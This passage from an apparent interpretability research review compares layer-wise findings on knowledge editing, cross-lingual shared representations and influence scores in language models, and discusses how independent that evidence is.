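Datta and colleagues also found that one fixed layer per model worked nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. The best layers differed much more between models than between datasets. Where an edit works best seems to depend mainly on the model rather than on where it stores a particular fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the match between tracing and editing also varies by model. In two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, the correlation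 between the two across layers was 0.98 for one model and 0.33 for the other, although three methods of locating facts agreed closely in both.

### Computing a behaviour and learning it

The multilingual studies are the best outside support for the influence pattern. They use different models and methods, and they also find that the middle of the network depends less on particular words than the two ends do. The block-diagonal approximation therefore probably did not produce the whole pattern.

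This evidence is not fully independent of the influence scores, however, because an influence term contains the same activations that these studies examine. If two translations of a sentence have similar activations in the middle layers, the influence term there multiplies two similarities, one of which is already high. The intervention experiments are more independent, because they measure how the model's answer responds to a large change in its activations.

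None of these studies shows that training changes the middle layers most. Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned one of their multilingual models on Arabic, German and Chinese separately, updated the transcoder for each new version, and compared its features before and after. The features changed most in the late layers, even though the shared features were in the middle. A German text might therefore have most of its influence near the output, even if the model processes the text's meaning in its middle layers. This evidence is indirect because the comparison measured the transcoder's features, not the model's weights, and changes in earlier layers also affect late activations.

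Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, found a similar division in models that answered questions in other languages about English passages. The models learned to encode questions in a form shared between languages during pretraining, and to find the answer in the passage during later training, which had its clearest effect in the last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sentence containing the answer had the greatest effect on the model's output for 36% of questions before the later training and 87% after. The influence profiles come from pretrained models, so they would not include such changes.
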